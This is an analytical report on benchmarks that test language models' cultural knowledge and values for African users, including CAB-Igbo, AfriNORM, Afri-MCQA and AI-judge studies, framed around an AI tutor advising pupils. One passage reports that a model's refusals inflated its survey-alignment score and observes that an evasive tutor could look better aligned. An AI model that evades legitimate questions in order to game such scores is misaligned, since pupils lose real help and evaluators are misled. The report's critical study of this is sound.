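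In Khan and colleagues' most dramatic result, even models told to represent a particular country gave answers that were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A better prompt reduced this to 1.94. But the comparison may exaggerate the problem, because the human figures appear to be national averages, which tend to lie close together, while each model had to choose whole options. One person in Lagos would probably also be far from the Nigerian average.

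Khan and colleagues state that their work does not show survey comparisons to be "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers publish their plans before they start and try to disprove their own results. Libovický recommends letting models reason before they answer, collecting dozens of answers and using several measures.

A finding that holds across different methods deserves more trust than any single score. GPT models from 2020 to 2024 leaned towards self-expression, as did three of four models from different companies in 2026, although the questions were largely the same. A ranking that puts one tutor at 0.74 and another at 0.71 for Kenya deserves very little trust unless it stays the same when the order of the answer options changes.

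### Whose answers should a tutor match?

Even a perfectly reliable score would not show whether a tutor should match the people surveyed. Rudo is a hypothetical fifteen-year-old in rural Zimbabwe whose parents are behind with her school fees. A man has offered to marry her, and she asks her AI tutor whether to accept or stay at school.

Scoring a tutor by how closely its answers match the spread of national opinion makes sense for predicting a survey, but not for giving advice. Interviewers for the World Values Survey ask whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl, but not what a girl in Rudo's position should do. Suppose they did, and 80 per cent of Zimbabwean adults wanted her to stay at school while 20 per cent wanted her to marry. A tutor that told every such girl to stay at school would score 0.80. To score 1, it would have to tell one girl in five to marry.

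Answers to general survey questions may not show what people would tell Rudo. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected values questionnaires and judgements about realistic situations from over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Questionnaire answers only weakly predicted which values people put first in a particular situation. Nobody has repeated this study in Zimbabwe, but a grandmother there could easily rate tradition highly and still want Rudo to finish school.

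The case for matching her parents is stronger. They know her and are responsible for her, and many families would distrust a tutor that dismissed them. On most everyday questions, such as how late she should study, the tutor should probably follow their wishes. But here her parents may be under pressure to accept the offer, and they may disagree with each other. A tutor that adopted their view could not help a girl who was asking because she feared the offer.

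The curriculum is the right target for most of what a tutor does. It has public authority, teachers know it, and Rudo's examinations depend on it. It could also guide what the tutor teaches about health, law and family life. But it is written for whole classes, and a tutor that answered a girl with unpaid fees only with a lesson on the value of education would leave her problem unsolved.

Zimbabwe's constitution is clearer. It grants the right to found a family to people aged eighteen or over, and in 2016 the Constitutional Court used it to strike down a law that let girls marry at sixteen. Two young Zimbabwean women who had married as children brought the case. A tutor that told Rudo she was too young to marry would therefore be following a Zimbabwean decision rather than importing a foreign one.

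Nigeria's constitution is less helpful. The country's Child Rights Act of 2003 sets the minimum marriage age at eighteen, but states had to adopt their own versions, and the constitution excludes marriages under Islamic and customary law from the federal legislature's power over marriage. A developer who wanted one rule for both countries would have to use an international agreement such as the African Union's protocol on women's rights.

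Some evidence suggests that a cultural match without such a limit carries risks. Zhou and colleagues gave survey questions to five older models and checked the answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters, including the African one. The models least similar to Western countries were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to give answers that violated rights. Some agreed, for example, that a husband should always know where his wife is. The difference is small, and other language models did most of the judging. The least Western model, BLOOM, was also an early one, so weak training may explain part of the difference. Still, the result shows that moving away from Western answers does not automatically make a model fairer to African girls.

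A tutor could instead try to match nobody's values and tell Rudo that marriage is a personal decision, but this treats marriage at fifteen as one reasonable choice among several. Survey scores can hide this kind of evasion. Wedgwood and colleagues left refused questions out of their calculations, so Gemini achieved the largest improvement in the study while giving usable answers to only 79 per cent of the questions. A tutor that avoided every difficult question about marriage could look better aligned than one that tried to help.

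No single target works for every question, and developers should stop looking for one. In Rudo's case, the law should set the limit. The tutor should tell her that she is legally too young to marry, ask whether anyone is pressing her, and direct her to a teacher, a relative she trusts or a child helpline. It could also help her look for support with school fees, since money may be the real reason for the offer. The tutor can use survey results to anticipate the opinions she is likely to hear at home and discuss them without contempt.

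If Rudo were nineteen, the law would allow either choice, and the values that surveys measure would matter much more. A tutor that leans towards self-expression might present marriage as giving up on herself, while one built to match a traditional average might present further study as selfish. A tutor should instead ask what she wants, what her family expects and whether she could do both. A developer could test this by asking the same question for a girl of fifteen and a woman of nineteen, many times and in different words. Zimbabwean teachers and young women could then judge whether the tutor was firm with the girl and open-minded with the woman.

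## An Igbo test of recognising and explaining a culture

Roughly 30 million people speak Igbo, most of them in southern Nigeria. The World Values Survey reports on Nigeria as a whole and has no questions about what a kola nut means to an Igbo family. A pupil in Owerri, Imo State, might need a tutor to explain that for a homework essay. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested eight models to see whether models that can pick the right answer from a list can also explain it.

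Their benchmark, CAB-Igbo, contains 296 questions. The team wrote them from Igbo community sources instead of web pages, partly so that models would be less likely to have seen them in training. Native speakers reviewed every question, and the team revised or removed any that the reviewers disagreed on. The questions cover food (73), festivals and religion (67), family (58), proverbs (38), social customs (35) and funerals (25). One question is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Others are about why a family may bury a child without mourning rites. The answer involves *ogbanje*, a child who, in Igbo belief, repeatedly dies and returns to the same mother.

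Each question exists in English and Igbo. Models answered by choosing from four options and, separately, by writing two to four sentences without seeing any options. Both formats test cultural knowledge, not values. Many questions also name the Igbo, so they do not show what a tutor would treat as normal when a pupil asks about funerals without mentioning a culture.

### Wrong answers that identify a mistake

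Each multiple-choice question has three wrong options, and the team designed each one to represent a particular misunderstanding.

| Type of wrong answer | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Western default | Explains the custom through Western assumptions, such as individualism | 292 |
| Shallow description | Recognises the surface of a custom but not its meaning | 256 |
| Another ethnic group's practice | Gives a Yoruba or Hausa custom instead of the Igbo one | 174 |
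| Pan-African generalisation | Gives a broad stereotype about Africa | 166 |

One question is about the proverb *E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke*. Uzor and colleagues explain it as meaning that people should share resources first within the extended family and then within the nuclear family. A model that chooses the Western default treats the Igbo family as a collection of individuals, because that answer gives everyone an equal individual portion, regardless of the family hierarchy, to promote "absolute egalitarianism".

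Developers could use a breakdown of the models' wrong choices by type, but the published results do not include one. If a tutor kept choosing Yoruba customs when asked about Igbo ones, for instance, it would need better sources on the differences between Nigerian peoples, and telling it that the pupil is Nigerian would not help.

Some of the wrong options may also be too easy to reject. The option about equal portions contains both "strictly" and "absolute", words that people who take many tests learn to distrust, and few American families would divide their resources that way. A more tempting wrong option, based on a Western assumption, would be that parents should provide for their own children before helping relatives. In English, seven of the eight models chose correctly at least 96 per cent of the time, and Uzor and colleagues acknowledge that scores this high leave little room to compare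 the best models. They could check whether the wording gives away the answer by showing models the four options without the question. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so a much higher score would mean that the options themselves reveal the answer.

### The gap between choosing and explaining

An Igbo linguist and native speaker marked the models' explanations for 59 of the questions without knowing which model had written each one. The linguist gave each explanation 0, 1 or 2 points each for cultural accuracy, depth, language, and how well it suited the question. With eight models and three combinations of English and Igbo, this produced 1,415 marked explanations.

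On these 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the correct option 87.0 per cent of the time but gave a fully accurate explanation only 2.3 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2 per cent and 26.0 per cent respectively. No other model gave a fully accurate explanation more than 4.5 per cent of the time. A multiple-choice test alone would have made GPT-4o mini appear to know Igbo culture well.

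People also find it harder to explain a custom than to recognise it, but the study did not compare the models with people. The researchers could have asked Igbo adults to write two to four sentences on the same questions, then mixed their answers with the models'. They did not compare results with another culture either. GPT-4o mini's score of 2.3 per cent might show a particular weakness on Igbo customs, or the model might do almost as badly on Bavarian ones if the marking were equally strict.

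The marking seems to have been strict. The averages imply that, of GPT-4o mini's 177 explanations, four received full marks for accuracy, three received one point and 170 received zero. Only two of Gemini's explanations received one point. Under the marking guide, partly accurate or superficial explanations earned one point. The linguist often labelled English explanations "shallow description", so one might expect many more of them to have earned a point. Markers also had to give the lower score when in doubt. A second linguist might have given partial credit to many of the same explanations.

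The scores for accuracy and depth were identical for every explanation, so in practice the linguist's judgement of accuracy counted twice. Uzor and colleagues argue that an explanation based on a mistake cannot have real depth. That would explain why inaccurate answers scored zero on both, but an accurate answer can still be thin, and the four-sentence limit left little room for detail.

The score for suiting the question added little information, because each model's average on it was within 0.02 points of the midpoint between its averages for accuracy and language. A fluent explanation that got the culture completely wrong therefore usually earned about three of the eight possible points. GPT-4o mini's average total of 3.3 in English mostly reflects good grammar.

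Uzor and colleagues recognise that having a single marker is a weakness, and plan to have two people mark 100 to 200 answers. The gap between choosing and explaining is probably real, since even Gemini's was large. Arif and colleagues also found that models did worse when they answered in free text than when they chose from options, although the gap was much smaller. The exact percentages are less reliable because they depend on one person's idea of a complete answer.

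### English and Igbo

The models took the multiple-choice test in three versions: one with instructions and questions in English, one with both in Igbo, and one with English instructions and Igbo questions. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for six of the models, including runs in which they played a character.

| Model | All English | All Igbo | English instructions, Igbo questions |
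|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2 | 98.1 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5 | 74.4 | 90.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0 | 46.1 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3 | 51.5 | 60.0 |

Llama 3.3 70B's score fell the most, from 99.0 to 46.1 per cent. But it still scored 91.6 per cent when only the questions were in Igbo, so most of the fall came from putting the instructions in Igbo too. The model may have been able to answer the question about the kola nut but unable to follow the instruction to reply with a single letter.

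Uzor and colleagues report that a linguist later found minor phrasing issues in the Igbo versions of the instructions, but at least one looks more serious. When the models played a character, the English instructions told them to avoid general Nigerian or African answers. The Igbo version of that sentence begins with *echefula*, which normally means "do not forget", so a literal reader would take it as a request for such answers. A ministry that translates a tutor's system prompt should have a second native speaker translate it back.

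The cultural accuracy of the explanations, by contrast, did not clearly change for six of the eight models when the question was in Igbo instead of English. Most of these six already scored close to zero for accuracy in English, so their scores could hardly fall. Igbo mainly made the writing worse. Llama 3 8B Lite averaged 3.0 out of eight points in English and 0.1 when everything was in Igbo, and one model produced a 167-word answer that was almost entirely a single repeated word. A pupil would notice that immediately, but could repeat a fluent, incorrect explanation of a ritual's meaning in an essay.

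Gemini's explanations were more accurate in Igbo, averaging 0.24 out of 2 when everything was in English, 0.58 with Igbo questions and 0.78 when everything was in Igbo. The study did not test why. One possible reason is that the Igbo questions contain a proverb's original words, which the model may have seen in its training text, while the English questions contain only a translation. For example, the English version of a proverb about a child who hangs his bag as high as he can reach begins "It is the height that a child's hand gets to", which someone who grew up with the saying might not recognise.

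### Personas, two states and a model trained on African languages

Uzor and colleagues also prompted the models to answer the multiple-choice test as a teenage boy, a married woman, a married man, a widow or a professor, each from either Imo or Ebonyi State. The researchers specified each persona's education and social class, and told the models to convince readers that their answers came from lived experience.

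The personas had no consistent effect across models. On average, they raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 10.4 percentage points and GPT-4o mini's by 1.6, but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's by 2.9. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed. Llama 3.1 8B improved with all ten personas, and most with the professor persona. It probably gained no knowledge of Igbo life from the prompt, and may have answered more carefully.

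Changing the state made even less difference, with gaps of 0.1 to 0.6 points between Imo and Ebonyi. Even a model that knew both states perfectly would have shown no difference, because the correct option was the same for both and the question writers had deliberately avoided customs that vary between regions. Uzor and colleagues first interpret the small gaps as evidence that the models attach no regional knowledge to the states' names, but they acknowledge that multiple choice may be the wrong way to test this. They did not collect written explanations under the personas.

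A better test would use greetings, burial customs or festival foods that differ between Imo and Ebonyi, with people from each state supplying the correct answers. If a model gave the Imo custom for both states, a pupil in Abakaliki, the capital of Ebonyi, would learn Imo's practice as her own. This could easily happen because standard written Igbo is closer to the speech of Imo, and Imo has a larger presence online.

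AfriqueQwen 14B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with extra training on African languages, had the highest multiple-choice score in English. Its score fell by 25 points when everything was in Igbo, half as much as Llama 3.3 70B's did, and personas lowered its accuracy by 5.5 points. It ranked second for explanation accuracy but averaged only 0.10 out of 2, compared with Gemini's 0.53. The errors included invented social titles and incorrect meanings for rituals.

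That is a respectable result for a fairly small model, since it did about as well as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B. The study did not test the original Qwen model, so it cannot show how much the African training helped. Text in Igbo is also not necessarily about Igbo customs. A model can learn a lot of grammar from an Igbo football match report without learning anything about customs involving kola nuts.

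### An AI judge and a native speaker

A linguist needs a long time to mark over a thousand explanations, so researchers often use another model instead. Uzor and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the other seven models' answers on the same four criteria. The table gives agreement beyond chance as Cohen's weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

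| Criterion | Linguist's average (0–2) | AI judge's average (0–2) | Identical scores (%) | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural accuracy | 0.05 | 0.57 | 60 | 0.11 |
| Depth | 0.05 | 0.51 | 60 | 0.10 |
| Language | 1.49 | 1.58 | 91 | 0.83 |
| Suits the question | 0.77 | 1.56 | 22 | 0.26 |

The judge, Gemini, agreed closely with the linguist about language but hardly at all about cultural accuracy. Their accuracy scores were identical 60 per cent of the time, but the linguist gave zero so often that a judge who always gave zero would have matched at least 94 per cent of the time. Gemini rated GPT-OSS 120B most accurate, with an average of 1.11, while the linguist gave the same explanations an average of 0.07.

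A judge needs to know a custom to notice a false account of it, and Gemini's own explanations were fully accurate only about a quarter of the time. It would probably mark a confident, well-written mistake as correct. The linguist was the only human marker, though, so some of the disagreement could also come from the linguist's strictness.

Newer judges still make cultural mistakes, and their accuracy varies by community. For *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people from five African communities to rate illustrated AI stories about living with diabetes. Five newer models, including GPT-5.5, rated the same stories. The models' ratings correlated strongly with those of the Luo raters in Kenya (0.82 to 0.89) and fairly strongly with those of the Hausa raters in Nigeria. For the Xhosa stories from South Africa, there was no reliable relationship. The models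 rated the Xichangana stories from Mozambique 35 to 45 points too high out of 100. The Mozambican raters disagreed about individual stories but agreed that the stories were poor, rating them 24.5 on average.

The raters' comments described errors much like CAB-Igbo's wrong options. Kikuyu, Luo and Xhosa raters all found *sadza*, a Zimbabwean food, in stories about their own communities. Another story presented *umxhentso*, a Xhosa dance, as food. Some stories had no obvious mistakes but nothing local either. A Xhosa rater said of one that "anybody from any culture could narrate" it. CAB-Igbo's multiple-choice questions cannot detect that problem, because every question already contains the relevant custom.

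*JuICE* (2026) tested how well AI judges find errors in texts about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The best judge overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55 per cent of the errors that native speakers confirmed, and fewer than half of the passages it flagged matched a confirmed error. The judges were worst at finding wrong associations and missing context. For example, one story set in Indonesia used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although many Indonesians associate it with funerals. Giving the judges definitions and examples of such errors helped, and someone could try the same with Igbo.

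AI judges are sometimes less generous than people. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages mostly gave language lessons higher marks than GPT-5.2 did. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge and a Swahili speaker agreed 95 per cent of the time on whether English and Swahili answers meant the same. That task is easier than checking an account of a ritual, but the judge still treated *utoto*, "childishness", as equivalent to saying that someone was still learning, and missed the word's harsh tone.

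*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests treating linguistic and cultural competence as separate abilities. A school system in Imo could, for example, let a model check a tutor's grammar while Igbo teachers check a sample of the tutor's explanations. The teachers' scores would also show whether the model could safely take over any of their work.

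### Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria

Uzor and colleagues created their own questions partly because they were dissatisfied with BLEnD, a widely used benchmark of everyday knowledge from 16 countries and regions. BLEnD includes questions about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria and Halloween celebrations there, although neither holiday is part of life in the communities the benchmark is supposed to represent.

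The questions arose when the benchmark's makers extended it. They took questions that people from each country had written about their own lives and reused them for other countries by changing the place name. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* about a question on what people in China eat for Thanksgiving.

A question about a foreign holiday can test whether a tutor wrongly assumes that local people celebrate it. If asked about Thanksgiving in Kano, a tutor that describes a roast turkey has assumed American life, while a good one would say that people there do not generally celebrate the holiday. The scoring has to reward that answer. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 language-culture pairs and let the local people supplying answers mark a question as not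 applicable to their culture. The extended version covers Hausa in Northern Nigeria but not Igbo.

A trap question, even when scored well, takes the place of one that someone in Kano might have written, perhaps about the horseback processions at Eid. Reusing questions does allow comparisons between countries, which CAB-Igbo cannot provide. A combined test could have a shared set of questions on topics that exist everywhere, such as meals and funerals, and a second set that each community writes for itself.

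Another objection from Branco and colleagues also applies to CAB-Igbo. People talking to a chatbot do not add "in Spain" to every question, so a benchmark that names the culture gives the model a hint it would not normally get. A pupil in Owerri would probably ask, "What should we do when visitors come?", without mentioning Igbo hospitality rituals. To measure Western defaults, the CAB-Igbo researchers would need to ask some questions again without the word "Igbo", once with the pupil's location in the system prompt and once without.

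### Newer tests

CAB-Igbo appeared in October 2026, but most of the models it tested were already old. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from around the start of 2025. No one seems to have published results for the leading models of late 2026, which may explain Igbo customs much better. The multiple-choice scores in English were already near the maximum, so a new comparison would have to concentrate on the explanations.

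*WISDOM* (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 39,838 proverbs and explanations by native speakers. All seven models tested had trouble with proverbs tied to a particular culture. The collection covers Moroccan, Egyptian and other North African varieties of Arabic, but not Igbo, Yoruba, Hausa or Swahili.

Uzor and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned Igbo culture in any language. Chukwu (2026) assumes instead that a model may already have the knowledge. *IlùBench*, Chukwu's test of newer models in Igbo and English, measures which kind of cultural reasoning a prompt can bring out. Gemini's results in CAB-Igbo partly support Chukwu's assumption. Its accuracy more than tripled on the same 59 questions when everything was in Igbo, so it must have had some knowledge that the English questions did not bring out. For the other models, whose explanations were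 almost always wrong in both languages, a lack of knowledge remains the simpler explanation.

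## Yoruba norms and what changes with the language

A pupil in Ibadan could ask an AI tutor in English how to greet her grandmother's friends, then ask again in Yoruba. If the answers differ, the tutor may be treating Yoruba customs as normal only when it writes in Yoruba, or it may be worse at Yoruba and make more mistakes. The same two explanations are possible for Hausa in Kano and Swahili in Dodoma. The difference matters for improving the tutor, because an instruction to respect local customs will not fix errors that come from misreading the question.

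In *SAFARI*'s stereotype tests, Claude Opus 4.5 endorsed about twice as many Ghanaian stereotypes in Akan as in English. It is hard to tell whether Akan brings out prejudices that the model doesn't express in English, or whether the model misread some of the Akan sentences and drew conclusions they did not support.

### Three possible answers to each question

The first version of AfriNORM, a benchmark by Gali and colleagues, contains 65 scenarios about Yoruba norms, on subjects such as respect, food, oaths, kingship, pregnancy and mourning. Local experts wrote the scenarios, and each has one answer that states the Yoruba norm and two wrong answers. For the neutral wrong answer, the researchers removed the cultural details from the question and asked a mainstream model such as ChatGPT to answer it. They made up the other by mixing elements of related customs with invented details. The kind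 of wrong answer a model chooses gives some idea of why it went wrong.

In the scene with Ade and the elder, the correct answer is that Ade must greet first because he is younger. In the neutral answer, he may wait, since people entering a room usually greet those already sitting there. In the invented answer, he must not speak until the elder has acknowledged him, which could sound right to someone who knows only that Yoruba people respect their elders.

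The two bias scores are percentages of all the answers a model gives:

Universal Commonsense Bias Score = neutral answers ÷ all answers × 100

Distractor Bias Score = invented answers ÷ all answers × 100

The first score measures how often a model agrees with ChatGPT's default answer, which could reflect a Western default. The table shows numbers of answers, calculated from the published percentages.

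| Model and language | Correct | Neutral | Invented | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 64 | 0 | 1 | 98.46 |
| GPT-5, Yoruba | 58 | 1 | 6 | 89.23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 62 | 2 | 1 | 95.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Yoruba | 58 | 2 | 5 | 89.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 55 | 6 | 3 | 85.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Yoruba | 34 | 6 | 25 | 52.31 |

Llama's English results add up to 64, so one answer seems to have gone missing.

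All three models did worse in Yoruba, and almost all the extra mistakes were invented answers. The number of neutral answers hardly changed. Gali and colleagues attribute the drop to confusion about Yoruba culture, not to the models falling back on general common sense.

The result does not suggest that English made the models more Western, since GPT-5 never chose a neutral answer in English. But the prompts in both languages identified the scenario as Yoruba, so this test, like the Igbo one, cannot show which norms the models default to when the prompt names no culture.

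### How much 65 questions can show

GPT-5's English and Yoruba scores differ by only six questions. If the language made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 3 to 7 per cent of the time, depending on whether the question GPT-5 missed in English was also one it missed in Yoruba. The drop is more convincing because the other two models also did worse in Yoruba. GPT-5 invented six answers and Gemini invented five, a difference too small to be meaningful.

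Llama's drop is too large to be bad luck, but the model still understood some of the Yoruba. It gave 34 correct answers, or 52.31 per cent. Gali and colleagues call this "barely above random chance", but guessing among three options would give about 22 correct answers, or 33 per cent, and would produce 34 or more only about once in a thousand attempts.

If Llama had been guessing, its mistakes would also have split about evenly between the two wrong options, but they split 25 to 6. It may have chosen the invented answers more often because they contain familiar Yoruba details, or because a strict prohibition looks like a safe choice in a question labelled as Yoruba.

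The order of the options could also be responsible. Gali and colleagues say they placed the correct answer first, and they do not mention shuffling. In Ade's question the norm comes first, the neutral answer second and the invented one last. If most questions follow this order, a model that defaults to the last option when uncertain will often choose invented norms, and a model that favors the first option will score well whatever it has learned about the culture. The prompt encourages choosing the first option because its sample reply gives "A" as the answer. At least one other question seems to use a different order, so the problem may be smaller than it looks. Repeating the test with shuffled options would be an easy way to find out.

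Llama's explanations are clearer evidence of weak comprehension. One question asks how a man should greet his wife when he comes home and finds her sitting down. When the question was in Yoruba, Llama chose a greeting that it translated as "welcome back, my love", although it was the husband who had come back. When the question was in English, it made a reasonable choice, *e ku ijoko*, a greeting for someone who is seated, but mistranslated it as "Welcome, I have returned".

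The Yoruba text may also be harder than necessary. The researchers wrote each question in one language, translated it by machine and had people correct the result. In Ade's question, the English neutral answer calls greetings "a two-way street", and the Yoruba version says almost literally that greeting is two ways, which a Yoruba reader might also find odd. Scores from Yoruba-speaking adults in both languages would show how much of the loss comes from the wording, but Gali and colleagues do not report any. The instructions seem to have stayed in English throughout, so misreading them probably did not lower the models' scores, though it may have done so for Llama 3.3 70B in the Igbo test.

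### Fifteen languages, in text and speech

*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested models' cultural knowledge in fifteen languages from twelve countries, including Yoruba, Hausa, Amharic and Zulu but not Swahili. Native speakers living in the countries took photographs or chose openly licensed ones, then wrote roughly 500 questions per language. Each question appears in both English and the local language, with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The writers also recorded themselves reading the questions and answers aloud. The prompts named the country.

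The researchers compared these scores with those from two existing tests that require little knowledge of African life. The first consists of general-knowledge questions, and in the second the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers in English, then its average in the African languages.

| Model | Cultural questions | General knowledge | Whether one sentence follows from another |
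|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7 → 76.3 | 94.0 → 83.5 | 89.7 → 76.3 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2 → 41.5 | 62.2 → 37.6 | 78.3 → 51.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | 49.8 → 31.3 | 73.8 → 36.1 | 81.1 → 34.3 |

Every model lost more points on the two general tests than on the cultural questions. Tonja and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is their understanding of the languages.

Comparing drops in percentage points can mislead, though, because guessing gives 25 per cent on the cultural questions and Qwen, which scored only 49.8 per cent in English, had little room to fall. It is fairer to compare how much of each model's lead over guessing disappeared. Qwen lost about three quarters of its lead on the cultural questions and about the same share on general knowledge, which suggests that it read African languages poorly but had no special difficulty with cultural questions in them.

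Gemini lost under 5 per cent of its lead on the cultural questions but about 15 per cent on general knowledge. If only comprehension mattered, its cultural score should have fallen further. The photographs may have helped, because they look the same whatever the language. The African-language questions may also have contained the local name of a dish or a garment, which would help the model retrieve information that an English description does not. Bilingual speakers who marked Gemini's free answers in eight of the languages scored it higher in the African languages than in English.

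These tests are only a rough control, because the general tests had no pictures and nobody matched their difficulty to that of the cultural questions. Scores on the cultural questions were also only weakly related to scores on the general tests, so something besides language skills must affect them. Part of the problem is missing knowledge, since even in English, Gemini answered only 38 per cent of the cultural questions correctly without answer options.

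Speech matters because many pupils speak a language they have never learned to read. Gemini did about as well with recordings as with text. The smaller models answered only 2 to 5 per cent of the spoken questions in African languages correctly when given no answer options. The two Qwen models identified the language correctly 2 to 4 per cent of the time, which is worse than picking one of the fifteen languages at random. A school that wants a spoken tutor in Luganda should check that the model can understand spoken Luganda before assessing its worldview.

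### Whether fluency brings local values

A model that learns Yoruba well may not express values that Yoruba speakers share. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this idea in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked six models to imagine surveying a group of people about an issue related to work, family, religion or politics, and to write the replies. The prompts named no country, so the language was the only clue to whose opinions the model should imagine. Another model labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with results from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

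Among Google's three Gemma models, those that were better at a language also matched its speakers' values better, in all four languages. Among OpenAI's three models, this pattern was clear only in English, and in Dutch the match got worse as language skills improved. When writing in Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion. Three had the same bias in Danish, and none had it in Portuguese.

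The models' answers also varied more between versions of a prompt than survey results vary between new samples drawn from the same respondents. A model's consistency across prompts was a better predictor of how well it matched people's values than its language skills were. Even the best matches reached a correlation of only about 0.4, where 1 would mean that the model ranked the issues by support exactly as people did.

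The study's four languages all originated outside Africa, and its six models all date from 2024 or earlier. But Portuguese is the main language of schooling in Angola and Mozambique, and the study compared the Portuguese answers only with opinion in Portugal and Brazil. If a tutor's values depended only on the language, it might give a pupil in Mozambique answers that reflect Portuguese or Brazilian values.

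In 2024, Aditi Khandelwal and colleagues also tested moral reasoning in Swahili. They gave moral dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 in six languages, using the Defining Issues Test, an American questionnaire that scores the reasons behind a decision. The models scored lower in Swahili and Hindi than in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. However, reasons based on general principles score highest on the test, above those based on rules or other people's approval. The models may have understood less in Swahili, or they may have given more weight to social duties in their Swahili answers, which would also lower their scores.

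Asking Swahili speakers the same questions would help decide between these readings. Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues made a similar comparison for Hausa culture in *Are Generative Language Models Multicultural?* (2024). They asked ChatGPT and native Hausa speakers 37 questions and compared the content and emotions of the answers.

### The claim that ChatGPT recognises 20 per cent of Hausa

Articles about AI in Africa often say that ChatGPT recognises only a fifth of sentences written in Hausa. If that were true of current models, there would be little point in asking about an AI tutor's outlook in Hausa.

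The claim has changed as it has spread. In August 2025, TRT World's *AI is finally trying to speak African languages* (2025) put the figure at 10 to 20 per cent and attributed it to "research". The website Human Progress quotes a passage from *Nature* that gives the same range. In September 2025, Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) credited *Nature* but replaced "sentences" with "requests", which makes it sound as if ChatGPT cannot respond to most questions in Hausa. By 2026 the range had become a single figure, 20 per cent, which the literary website Brittle Paper found in an article by the researcher James Maisiri for the UNESCO Courier's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

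The figure probably comes from a much narrower test. In *Fumbling in Babel*, Chen, Adebara and colleagues (2023) gave the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sentences in 670 languages and asked the models to name each language. Without a list to choose from, GPT-4 named the right language or a close relative for 28 per cent of the sentences. It scored over 90 per cent for 100 languages and zero for 382. It also mistook several other Nigerian languages, including Igala, for Yoruba.

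Chen and colleagues do not discuss Hausa specifically, so the link is likely but not certain. If the link is right, "recognises" originally meant "can name", and the result depended on fifteen Hausa sentences. Chen and colleagues warn that a model's ability to name a language may not reflect how well it handles harder tasks in that language.

The claim is no longer true of current AI. In Tonja and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, identified the fifteen African languages, including Hausa, almost perfectly from recordings alone.

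Teaching in Hausa is harder for an AI model than recognising the language. *Why Large Language Models Fail for Hausa Educational Content* (2026) reports persistent failures on examination questions translated from English, particularly because the translations left out or distorted parts of the text. A pupil would also struggle with such questions, so the failures partly reflect bad translation. Chair (2026), in *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, argues that such gaps can become a safety problem when people rely on a system for healthcare. An AI tutor in Kano that explained malaria treatment well in English and badly in Hausa would be dangerous even if its values and assumptions were the same in both languages.

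### Telling a different worldview from weaker comprehension

So far, the evidence that models understand African languages less well is stronger than the evidence that their worldview changes with the language. Llama's explanations in AfriNORM and Qwen's scores in Afri-MCQA point to weak comprehension. For stronger models such as GPT-5, the gap between languages is small enough that a few badly worded questions could account for much of it.

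A proper control would pair each cultural question with a question of equal difficulty that requires no cultural knowledge. Ade's question, for example, could have a partner about an imaginary chess club, where the rules say that whoever is sitting down must speak first. Ade is sitting when another member comes in, and the model has to say what Ade must do. The question itself contains the rule, so anyone who can read it can answer it. Researchers would put both questions to the model in English and in Yoruba, then calculate:

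unexplained loss = (cultural score in English − cultural score in Yoruba) − (control score in English − control score in Yoruba)

Suppose a model fell from 95 to 80 per cent on the cultural questions and from 95 to 82 on the controls. Weaker comprehension would account for 13 of the 15 points. If the control score stayed at 95, the model could evidently read Yoruba at that level, and something else would have to explain the 15-point drop.

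Yoruba-speaking adults should try the questions first, because two questions that are equally hard in English may not be equally hard in translation. The test would also need far more than 65 pairs. With scores around 85 per cent, the margin of error on the unexplained loss would be roughly 17 points with 65 pairs and 6 points with 500.

GPT-5 missed only seven questions in Yoruba, so a quicker check would be to have it translate those seven into English and ask a Yoruba speaker to read the translations. Wrong translations would mean the model had probably misread the questions, while correct ones would mean it had understood the words and still chosen the wrong answer.

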